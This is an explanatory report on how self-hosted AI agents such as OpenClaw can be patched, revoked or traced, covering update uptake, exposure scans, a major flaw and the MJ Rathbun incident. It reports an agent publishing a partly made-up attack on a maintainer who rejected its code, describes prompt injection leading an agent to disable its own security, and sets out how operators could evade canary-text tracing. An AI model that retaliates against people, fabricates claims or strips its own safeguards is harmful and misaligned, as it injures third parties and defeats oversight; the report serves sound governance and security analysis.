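# Governing self-hosted AI agents that no central party can patch or revoke

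## What a self-hosted agent is made of and who can change each part

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email, editing files or running other programs, and that runs on a machine its user controls instead of on the maker's servers. The best-known software for running one is OpenClaw, an open-source project by the developer Peter Steinberger. By May 2026, five months after its first commit, it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Anyone can copy it, and the person or organisation that runs a copy (its operator) controls that copy. So when someone finds a dangerous flaw in the software, no company can repair every copy or switch them all off. Outsiders still have some control over these agents, but how much depends on which part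 of the agent they are trying to change.

MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026) describes one such agent. Its writer installed OpenClaw on a Mac mini, named the agent Navi and talked to it through the messaging app Telegram. Navi could use the writer's Gmail, control the lights and speakers, and send a spoken report each morning based on the calendar and to-do list. The language model was Claude Opus 4.5, which ran on Anthropic's servers. The Mac stored the agent's settings, memories and instructions in ordinary folders.

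An agent like this has six parts. The model produces text, including requests for action. The agent framework, here OpenClaw, connects the model to tools, memory and schedules. Skills are add-ons that let the agent do new tasks. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services. The last two parts are the host machine and its network connection.

| Part | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it | Can the operator refuse? |
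|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's provider | The provider | No, but the operator can switch to another model |
| Agent framework | The operator, the agent itself, and the maintainer if the operator installs updates | Nobody outside the machine | Yes |
| Skills | The operator, the agent, sometimes the skill's author | A sharing site can stop offering a skill, but installed copies stay | Usually |
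| Credentials | The service that issued them | The same service | No, but the operator can apply for new ones |
| Host machine | The operator, and anyone who breaks in | The operator, or the hosting company if the machine is rented | At home yes, on a rented server no |
| Network connection | The operator and the internet provider | The internet provider | No, but the operator can find another line |

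Outsiders have the most obvious power over the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Full access returned on July 1. Operators whose agents used those models had no say, but they could switch to another provider. In OpenClaw, this means changing one line in a configuration file, according to ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial guide.

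The maintainer of the framework, meaning whoever writes and releases the software, can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default, and operators can also turn off the check for new versions (*Automatic updates*). Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, also runs on users' machines, but its standard installation updates itself in the background unless the user opts out. A maintainer that turns on automatic updates by default can therefore change the software on many machines it does not own.

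The agent can change the framework too. OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the logged-in user and can modify its own code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a theoretical attack in which instructions hidden in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection) could lead it to rewrite its code and disable its security features. A safeguard stored in that code may therefore fail if the agent is manipulated.

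Skills have many more authors. Each consists of a script and a plain-language description of how to use it, and anyone with a GitHub account can upload one to ClawHub, OpenClaw's sharing site. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill there lets agents find and add further skills on their own. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), some skills also download scripts from a remote server during installation or use, and whoever controls that server can change what the skill does without the operator's knowledge. Navi also wrote some of its own skills. When the writer asked for a way to transcribe voice messages, Navi produced a skill in two minutes, and no sharing site controls a skill made this way.

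OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where the credentials for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and the model accounts are stored on the operator's disk. The operator owns those files, but a key works only while the issuing service accepts it, so Google could cut Navi off from Gmail without touching the Mac mini. The machine itself is less protected than many owners might assume. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, anyone who can change the files in OpenClaw's folder counts as a trusted operator, and by default the agent runs commands on the machine without asking for approval. The gateway, the component that takes in messages and commands, should accept connections only from the machine it runs on, but *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for AI agents, notes that operators often open it to the whole internet, by mistake or by choice.

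Perez argues that in agentic AI the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. This describes a company's cloud service better than it describes Navi. The MacStories writer can stop Navi by unplugging the Mac mini, but the problem is that nobody else can.

### Patching, revoking, isolating and removing

The phrase "shutting down an agent" covers four different acts. Patching is installing a new version that removes a known flaw. Revocation is withdrawing a program's ability or permission to run or to use a service. Isolation is cutting the machine off from the network or blocking the route outsiders use to reach it. Removal is deleting the program.

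Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in OpenClaw to break into Navi and copies the key to the writer's Gmail. A patch closes the flaw, but the attacker still has the key. If Google revokes the key, both the attacker and Navi lose access to the mailbox, and the flaw stays open. Isolation keeps new intruders out, but it also blocks the patch if it cuts the whole connection. Removing OpenClaw removes the flaw, but the copied key still works.

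Some of an agent's work can also outlast the agent. The MacStories writer had Navi set up a scheduled job on the Mac mini that checks a news feed every few hours and creates a project in a to-do app. Once such a job exists as an ordinary script, it can keep running after Anthropic refuses to serve the model. Perez says more generally that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

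The four acts also differ in who can carry them out. Google can revoke a key and an internet provider can cut a line without the operator's help. Patching and removal require access to the machine, so an outsider can do either only through remote intervention, meaning a change to the device over the network without its owner's action. Perez notes that even if a model resists being stopped, its output does nothing until a program executes it, and ordinary measures will stop the program, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. These are all forms of revocation or isolation, which are most of what an outsider can do about a self-hosted agent.

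### Three kinds of deployment

Navi combines a self-hosted framework with a hosted model. Every request to the model passes through Anthropic, which can watch for abuse, limit use and close the account. These controls are strong but easy to evade, since a banned operator can move to another provider.

A fully local agent uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without its maker, so the provider's monitoring, usage limits and account bans no longer apply. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 internet-reachable hosts running Ollama, a popular program for serving such models, over 293 days. More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to have the model operate other software, and at least 201 used standard prompts that remove safety guardrails. These figures do not show how many agents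 exist, because a host that supports tool calling may have no tools connected, and a correctly configured machine is closed to the internet and does not appear in a scan.

That leaves the services the agent uses and the companies that supply its computing and internet connection. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed using both. Cloud companies could ask customers with large deployments for proof of safeguards, and banks or websites could turn away agents without an identifier. The paper acknowledges that an agent can avoid the identifier check by using a website the way a person would. Checks by cloud companies also don't cover an agent running on a computer in someone's home, such as a Mac mini.

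Cloud companies could still act against many self-hosted installations. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned the internet for exposed Ollama installations over a year and found that ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 46.69% of their observations, counting each address once for every day it appeared. But SentinelLABS placed about 32% of its hosts on telecom and residential networks, where there is often no hosting company to end a contract. It could not classify the networks of another 16 to 19%.

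The operator also loses the ability to shut down an agent that holds its own keys on shared infrastructure. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that keep their cryptographic keys inside sealed hardware on machines belonging to many unrelated people, and that pay for their computing out of their own funds. On one platform, Spore.fun, even the developers who launched an agent cannot terminate it. Ordinary services can still refuse to serve such an agent, and it can run out of money.

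### Why people run their own

People self-host agents for mostly ordinary reasons. One is privacy. OpenClaw keeps its memory and settings on the owner's disk, and ClawDocs notes that with a local model, nothing leaves the machine. A hosted model offers less privacy because the provider still receives whatever the agent sends it. Another reason is cost, though the evidence from MacStories is mixed. The scheduled job replaced one that had run on a paid automation service, but the writer also used 180 million tokens (the units in which providers meter text) on Anthropic's paid interface. The writer cared more about control. ChatGPT and Claude do what their developers allow, whereas the owner of an OpenClaw agent decides what it can do and can inspect how it does it. SentinelLABS worries about exposed hosts but acknowledges that open-weight models permit research and kinds of deployment that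 hosted services cannot match.

The lack of a central switch also protects users. Although the June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, the switch cut off everybody. Someone running an open-weight model at home would have been unaffected. The substitutes for a switch also carry dangers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, having them monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services worked only with agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, however invasive.

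An unauthorized person can also gain control of a switch. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had simply changed a display name to match the owner's. A switch that worked on every copy of a popular agent would be a much more attractive target for attackers.

The independence that protects operators from bad orders also lets negligent operators ignore good ones, which may harm other people. For example, attackers who take over a home machine can send malicious traffic through it, and many websites will trust that traffic because it appears to come from a household.

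### How a flaw lingers after the fix

Even a good patch spreads one installation at a time. A simple model describes the pace:

share still vulnerable after *t* days = *u* + (1 − *u*) · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*u* is the share of installations that nobody ever updates, and *h* is the half-life among the rest, meaning the number of days in which half of those still unpatched get the patch. The figures below are invented and assume 100,000 installations.

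| Never updated (*u*) | Half-life (*h*) | Vulnerable at day 14 | Vulnerable at day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 days | 60,000 | about 20,900 |
| 20% | 7 days | 40,000 | about 20,000 |
| 10% | 14 days | 55,000 | about 11,000 |

Halving the half-life helps a lot in the first two weeks, which matters if attackers move quickly. By day 90 it makes almost no difference, because the share that never updates sets a floor. Urging everyone else to hurry doesn't lower that floor, so getting below it requires reaching people who would otherwise never update.

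Measured behaviour looks worse than the invented numbers. For five known flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and rechecked them on the last day of the study, in February 2026. Only 0.43 to 2.90% had upgraded in place, while 30 to 65% had disappeared. The vulnerable share of the whole population often fell anyway. For a flaw that let outsiders bypass authentication, it fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new arrivals tended to run newer versions, so the drop does not show that operators were patching.

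Ollama serves models and is not an agent framework, so its users may behave differently from OpenClaw's. The upgrade rate is probably also somewhat too low, because the study counted internet addresses rather than machines. A home computer that changed address and then upgraded would count as one departure and one arrival. The formula also leaves out addresses that first appeared after the starting date already running a version older than the fix. The study found between 882 and 1,796 of these for each flaw, and the most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. If people keep installing old copies, the number of vulnerable machines can stay above the floor indefinitely, and a fix has to reach the installation guides and ready-made packages they copy from as well as the machines already running.

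## OpenClaw and how fixes reach agents on their owners' machines

OpenClaw's maintainers have usually released a new version every day or two, but by default each operator has to install it by hand. In its first year, the project had one notorious flaw and several hundred lesser ones, and it went through an outside audit and a near-complete overhaul. There is good evidence about how the maintainers release fixes, but much less about how many of those fixes reach operators' machines.

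### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on a Mac in Vienna and released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on January 29, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). A scanner can tell these names apart and use them to estimate roughly how old an installation is.

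The software spread within days. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the security company Bitsight found almost 1,000 installations in a general survey of the internet between January 1 and 27, and more than 30,000 by February 8 using a dedicated daily scan. Some of that increase comes from the more targeted scanning, but the daily count also rose by 177% between January 27 and 28. Steinberger was warning at the time that most non-technical people should not install the software.

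On February 14, Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI, and the project began passing to an OpenClaw Foundation with money and technical help from OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts*. Steinberger later wrote on OpenClaw's blog that he and a Foundation employee handle the releases, Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, and most of the other maintainers have day jobs.

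*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that work on the core code and the creation of new skill listings were both falling from their spring peaks by the end of the study. That doesn't show that people have stopped running their copies. If people lose interest faster than they uninstall, forgotten copies will add to the number that never update.

### How a new version gets onto a machine

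Operators normally update OpenClaw by typing the command `openclaw update`, which fetches the latest version, checks the configuration and restarts the gateway. OpenClaw's *Updating*, a guide from July 2026, also explains how operators can rerun the installer or fetch the package themselves from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

The release channel determines what the command fetches. OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes four channels, and the automatic updater handles each one differently.

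| Channel | What it contains | What the automatic updater does, if switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The regular release, recommended for most users | Installs it after a delay that varies between machines |
| Extended-stable | An older version with later security and reliability fixes added | Never installs anything, only shows a notice |
| Beta | The newest release, often still in testing | Starts an update as soon as it finds a newer release |
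| Dev | The code the developers are working on now | Checks every hour, on copies installed from the code repository |

The automatic updater was off by default in July 2026 and still off by default in the September documentation. Operators can switch it on with one change in a settings page or a configuration file, but it also needs the gateway to run as a managed service. This means that the operating system runs the gateway in the background and a separate process can stop it, replace it and start it again. If the operator launched the gateway in a terminal window instead, it can notify the operator of an update but will not install it.

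With both in place, an installation waits for a built-in delay before applying a stable update, then for an extra period that differs from machine to machine so that they don't all update at once. In July the default delay was six hours, followed by a spread of twelve more. The September documentation still describes the delay and the spread but no longer gives their length. After these waits, the gateway announces the update, lets current work finish and starts a one-minute countdown. After 15 minutes it goes ahead even if the agent is still busy. An administrator can postpone this once, by an hour.

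Staggering the updates can also limit how many machines receive a bad release, because some machines update hours after others. This helps only if somebody notices the problem and withdraws the release within those hours.

Operators can also turn off all update checks and notices with one setting, which OpenClaw's documentation explicitly says overrides the automatic updater even when that is on. Another setting blocks automatic installation. Both are useful, for example while recovering from a failed update, but an operator who turns off the checks and forgets about it will get no more notices from the software about new fixes.

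OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* announced the extended-stable channel in July 2026 and presents it as the choice for critical work. The channel offers a monthly release, to which the maintainers add security fixes but not new features. They support each release until the next one appears, which is at least a month. But the channel never updates itself, so operators must install an update by hand roughly every month or fall out of support. OpenClaw's *Release policy* also excludes the native apps from the channel.

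Even diligent operators sometimes have no newer release to install. According to Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days when it stopped for nearly seven weeks to finish version 2.0. Operators on the stable channel could not get a newer release during that time.

### The January flaw

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253. An attacker sends the operator a link. When the operator clicks it, the page steals the secret token that authorizes the browser to send commands to the gateway. The page then connects to the gateway through the operator's browser, switches off the safety controls and runs any commands the attacker chooses.

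Closing the gateway to the internet is no protection because the browser is already on the machine, as the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 at the end of January, so operators had a few days to install the fix before the details became public on February 3.

The same version fixed two other serious flaws, one in the Mac app and one that let an agent break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what a program can access. In April, the maintainers fixed four more flaws reported by the security company Cyera. The fixes existed, but it is harder to establish who installed them.

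SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, published the most quoted figures on February 9, eleven days after the date in the fixed version's number. Its researchers found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 12,812 were open to complete takeover and that most were running older versions. SecurityScorecard put the share on older versions at 78% and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), classed 63% of deployments as exploitable.

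These figures are hard to reconcile. The 12,812 is 32% of the installations and 45% of the addresses, though the second comparison mixes units because one address can host several installations. It is not 63% of either total. For 12,812 to be 63%, the total would have to be about 20,300, which is fewer than the 24,034 installations the company found in its first search.

The most likely explanation is that the count kept changing. SecurityScorecard's public dashboard refreshed every 15 minutes, as the independent *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* notes, and different outlets copied different numbers. For example, HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports 42,900 addresses. Its figure of 15,200 is 63% of 24,034, so the percentage may come from dividing a later count by an earlier one.

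The 78% probably measures something different, because "older" may mean older than the newest release. If so, with a new release about every two days, a copy that had the January fix could already count as old by February 9, and the 78% would overstate the number of unpatched copies. The safest reading is that about a third of the installations SecurityScorecard could see were open to takeover a week and a half after the fix.

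Official bodies reacted quickly. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre issued a warning about the flaws, stressing how much of a machine the agent can reach. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated several OpenClaw cases, including one of exposed control panels. It found that a few methods recurred, among them prompt injection and changes to the agent's own configuration. Warnings like these can prompt operators to update, but only if the operators read them.

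### What the scans count and what they miss

Later counts vary so widely that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | more than 30,000 in total |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| February, at the peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 |
| Late March | Live checks cited by *ASTELD* | about 500,000 |

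The March 31 figure and the February peak come from longform.social, which also explains one reason the counts differ. Some scanners count only machines whose first reply names the software, which misses most of them. Others recognise OpenClaw from details of how it responds. Counts also depend on the period they cover, because a two-week total includes machines that were online for one afternoon, while a single day's count does not.

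Another widely repeated number, 245,000 exposed installations, adds about 65,000 hits from one scanner to about 180,000 from another. Both scanners search the same internet, so the sum double-counts any machine they both found. The true figure would be about 180,000 if the larger set included every machine in the smaller one, and 245,000 only if the sets didn't overlap, which is implausible for two tools looking for the same program.

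The largest figure is also somewhat suspect. *ASTELD* reports 500,000 exposed installations alongside "15,000+" that were directly exploitable, a number very close to HEAL Security's 15,200 from February. The number exposed had supposedly grown more than tenfold while the number exploitable had barely changed. Nearly all the new installations could have been patched, but somebody could equally have reused an old count.

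All of these scans miss agents that accept only local connections, which is how OpenClaw is meant to run, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Censys also found no reliable public figure for installations behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic to other people's sites. Bitsight's daily scan checked only the default port, so it missed installations that used another. Machines the scans miss are safer from most flaws, but CVE-2026-25253 worked on them just as well, so the number of exposed installations is a poor measure of how many are vulnerable to it.

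An exposed installation can still require a password or token. Cruz tried the setup and found that it lets operators choose where the gateway listens, including on the local machine only. Operators who chose to open it got a browser error and then had to enter a password or token, although the single letter "a" was enough. Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, says the gateway listens to the whole network by default. Cruz's account, Censys and *ASTELD* all suggest that it does not, although *ASTELD* adds that misconfigured Docker packages (ready-made bundles for running software) often open it up. Some people may therefore have exposed an agent without choosing to.

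Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some of the attackers ignored the language model and tried to make the gateway revert to its pre-patch behaviour.

Hosting was even more concentrated for OpenClaw than for Ollama. Techzine reports that 45% of the installations SecurityScorecard found were on Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba could have warned the owners of nearly half of them or cut those installations off.

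### How fast operators update

Bitsight's scans are the closest thing to a direct observation. After the project was renamed OpenClaw, the number of installations identified as Clawdbot fell, as one would expect if people were updating, but the number identified as Moltbot rose. Cruz could not find the cause, but people were evidently still installing a version that its makers had replaced. Because the renaming and the January fix came at the same time, a copy still identified as Moltbot was almost certainly unpatched. It might also have had no password, because earlier versions let operators run them without one.

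Suppose the 78% did mean copies without the January fix, and eleven days had passed. Very different pairs of values in the formula for the vulnerable share would then fit that figure equally well.

| Never updated (*u*) | Half-life (*h*) that gives 78% at day 11 | Vulnerable share at day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 days | 13% |
| 50% | 13 days | 50% |
| 70% | 6 days | 70% |

One measurement isn't enough to tell whether everyone updates slowly or a few people update immediately and most never do. The estimated half-life also depends on which measurement is used. If the right figure is 32%, and everyone updates eventually, the half-life drops to about a week.

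The formula also leaves out newcomers. Most of the OpenClaw installations that Bitsight counted by February 8 had appeared in the preceding two weeks, so the share on old versions depended largely on which versions newcomers had installed. Rechecking the same addresses later, as Xu and colleagues did for Ollama, would separate newcomers from existing installations, but even that is difficult because many addresses come and go. In their data, 26.4% of addresses appeared on only one day, and roughly 775 arrived and 761 left each day.

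The documentation allows a better estimate for operators who use the automatic updater. Under the July defaults, half of those machines would have a new stable release about 12 hours after it came out, and all of them after 18, provided they were switched on and nothing failed. That 12-hour half-life is far shorter than any in the table. No figure is available for the share of operators who have turned the updater on. OpenClaw's daily update check sends some information over the internet, so the project may be able to estimate how versions spread, at least among operators who leave the checks on.

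### Advisories and the audit

An operator who falls behind on updates misses many fixes. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the version that fixes it. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, and Steinberger reported 535 published by April 30. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 602 up to May 15.

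That works out to nearly eight a day in February, a little over five from March to mid-April, and between four and five after that. The pace was slowing, as Steinberger said. But an operator who didn't update for a month that spring would have been running a copy with well over a hundred published flaws, each described in a notice that attackers could also read.

Most of these were not emergencies. Of the 446 that Zhang and colleagues examined, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The count also reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Steinberger complains that people can advance their careers by finding any flaw in such a famous project, and says the maintainers had closed 746 of 1,309 reports as invalid. Many described little more than an agent running commands, which it is meant to do. Steinberger also says much of the hardening dealt with threats that most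 owners never face, because they arise only when several people share an agent.

Still, some of the flaws came from the design, and fixing them one at a time does not remove the cause. OpenClaw keeps a list of permitted commands and checks each command against it by reading the text. Attackers found many ways to make a forbidden command look like a permitted one, such as splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories against this part of the software and trace them to the same mistaken assumption. They also show that three flaws, none rated critical, could be chained to take over the machine. An operator who had installed two of the three fixes might have felt safe, but whether the chain still worked would depend on which fix was missing.

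The security firm Trail of Bits carried out the most thorough outside check of OpenClaw, as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own post, lists 24 confirmed flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers included the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, so both the stable and extended-stable channels received them.

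One lesson from the audit was that OpenClaw needed to keep checking permissions during long tasks, so that an agent would lose access as soon as the operator revoked it instead of when the task ended. The audit found 24 flaws, a modest number after more than 600 advisories. This is some evidence that the software has improved, although a fixed-length audit and an open call for reports are different ways of searching for flaws.

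### What version 2.0 leaves off

Version 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out on August 30, 2026. Rudolph, the Foundation's community manager, writes that it contains about half of all code changes the project has ever accepted. The release made installation much simpler and moved much of the configuration out of the initial setup. Fewer people will see the settings they are accepting, so the defaults matter more.

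Several of those defaults put convenience first. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising an article in The Register, reports that the new sandbox for untrusted code is off unless the operator turns it on. A new store for passwords and keys saves them to disk unencrypted. According to an August copy of the project's introduction, tools run directly on the machine in the main session unless the operator has configured a sandbox. OpenClaw recommends reading the security guides before opening the gateway to others. By default, however, the operator must first approve strangers who message the agent.

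Steinberger had defended the defaults against an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and the agents fared badly. He objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents far more power than a normal installation has. He said OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that groups should split up their agents and turn on sandboxing. That was a reasonable defence of the software at the time. Version 2.0 weakens it somewhat, because its shared sessions let several people work with the same agent, while the sandbox he recommends for groups is still off by default.

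### Should updates install themselves?

In the independent guide *How to Configure OpenClaw Auto Updates*, Hex (2026) gives the plainest defence of leaving updates to the operator. Hex argues that an assistant connected to someone's messages, files and perhaps command line should not change unless its owner asks for it. The maintainers express a related worry. Rudolph attributes the seven-week gap partly to not wanting to give people an update that broke what they already had, and Steinberger concedes that some security fixes took features away from ordinary users.

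Updates can break an agent, and version 2.0 illustrates the risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises operators to make a backup before upgrading because the new version stores its records in a different kind of database. Going back is also hard because, according to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, a version cannot open a database newer than itself. If an agent upgraded overnight without a usable backup, its owner could have no easy way to return to the earlier version.

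But this argument applies much less to automatic security fixes than to automatic feature upgrades, and the extended-stable channel exists to separate the two. Its releases should be the least likely to break anything, yet it is the only channel where operators cannot turn on automatic updates. The maintainers may be thinking of companies that test every version before using it. Those companies could disable automatic updates, but someone running an agent on a Mac mini in a cupboard may never think to enable them.

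The argument from control is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Operators keep control under either default as long as they can change it, and Claude Code already updates itself unless its users opt out. The default determines what happens to people who make no decision. Hex's point about surprise has some merit, though, because a one-minute countdown and a single one-hour postponement are not much use to an owner who is asleep.

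Another objection is that an automatic updater would also deliver a malicious release if attackers hijacked the project. OpenClaw's existing update command already carries some of this risk. Some users set npm to hold back new packages for a while in case they turn out to be harmful, and according to the July guide, the command overrides this waiting period. A person who types the command probably wants that. On a machine that updates unattended, the updater's own delay would have to provide the same protection, and a few hours is little time to discover a well-hidden attack.

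However, the present default puts other people at risk as well as the operator. Intruders who take over an agent can send messages in its owner's name and read what other people have written to the owner. Those people had no say in whether the software was up to date. A default that installed only security fixes, after a delay of about a day, would meet most of the maintainers' concerns and shrink the group that never updates. It would still not reach gateways started in a terminal, operators who had turned off the checks, or copies already running with the old default. Owners of those copies would have to install one more update by hand before later ones could install automatically.

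## Agents whose operators cannot be found

Automatic security fixes help when an operator has neglected an agent, but not when the agent is harming someone while working as its operator set it up. That happened in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Nobody who saw the attack could tell who was running the agent.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

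Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project was receiving a lot of poor AI-written code, so its maintainers required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the change. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun then proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal.

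The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It made up some of the details, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

GitHub's activity records show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday, February 10 to the morning of Friday, February 13. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, although someone could have told it beforehand to hit back at critics.

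About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator, OpenClaw ran with its own accounts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from the operator's personal data. The agent ran scheduled jobs to check GitHub for mentions, find projects and propose fixes. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally.

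The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

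These odds are hard to refine because the operator's account is unverified and the best evidence, the agent's internal files, is gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*, a notice on the agent's GitHub profile said the agent would stop all activity indefinitely. The operator deleted the virtual machine and a rented server, which made the files unrecoverable.

### Who could have stopped it

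Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He added that it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent was running on. He was right about OpenClaw agents as a group, but this one depended on several companies, some of which could have stopped at least part of what it was doing.

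GitHub had the most direct control. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code proposals, comments and blog, so suspending one account would have halted all of its known public activity. GitHub needed only the public account name to do this. There is no report that GitHub acted. Shambaugh had asked its staff not to delete the account, to preserve a public record, but a site can in principle stop an account from posting without erasing its earlier posts. Suspension would have left the agent running, and the operator could have opened another account or moved the agent to another site.

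The model providers could have closed the operator's accounts, but they would first have had to identify them. A post on GitHub doesn't show which model wrote it, let alone who paid for the model. Each provider saw only some of the agent's requests, and a ban by one would have left the others available. No provider is known to have intervened.

Some bystanders apparently tried to trigger a refusal. Two readers commenting on Shambaugh's blog said that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models stop responding. This could work only while the agent was using one of those models. The phrase may also have hindered the victim, since the readers gave it as the reason chatbots kept breaking off when Shambaugh asked them to research the incident.

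The hosting company could have switched off the server if it had known which customer to look for, but outsiders had no way to find the server's address. GitHub could probably see the address the agent connected from, although an operator can hide an address behind a relay. GitHub could have passed that address on, but there is no report that anyone tried this. If the agent had run on a home computer, only the internet provider could have cut it off, by disconnecting the household.

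The operator could have stopped the agent at any time and had heard about the reaction from the agent itself. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. Shambaugh had publicly invited whoever was responsible to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and he later asked the operator to shut the agent down. The operator did so, but someone who had set out to harass Shambaugh could have ignored the request.

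"Impossible" also overstated the difficulty of tracing the operator. Shambaugh later found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt. Investigators with legal powers can go further. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue that platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders are enough to solve individual cases. They worry that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

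### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut for tracing agents that use hosted models. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks each model provider to search its logs for that text within a narrow time window. A provider that finds a match can identify the account, then warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a court order.

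MJ Rathbun regularly checked GitHub for mentions of itself, so a comment containing an invented reference code would probably have reached whichever model it was using. Using several providers would not have hidden the operator if the investigators had asked all of them.

An operator who expects this can put a program between the agent and the model to rewrite everything the agent reads. In one of the team's tests, codes in file names still reached the model 90% of the time after this rewriting, but codes in a web page's metadata reached it only 24% of the time. The team therefore marks the text with properties that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a page, when it faces a determined operator. Each of these properties appears in many conversations, so the investigators secretly pick a combination of them.

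Suppose they choose 5 properties from a list of 30, and the provider reports a match when it finds at least 3 of them. The operator knows the list but not the choice. To escape, the operator must remove at least 3 of the chosen 5. The formula in *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the probability of escape when the operator removes *s* of the 30 properties from everything the agent reads:

P(escape) = Σ C(*s*, *i*) · C(30 − *s*, 5 − *i*) / C(30, 5), summed over *i* = 3, 4, 5

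Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Removing 10 properties gives a 19% chance of escape, removing 20 gives 81%, and removing 28 makes escape certain. The properties are chosen to be ones the agent needs for its work, so removing that many would also make it much less useful.

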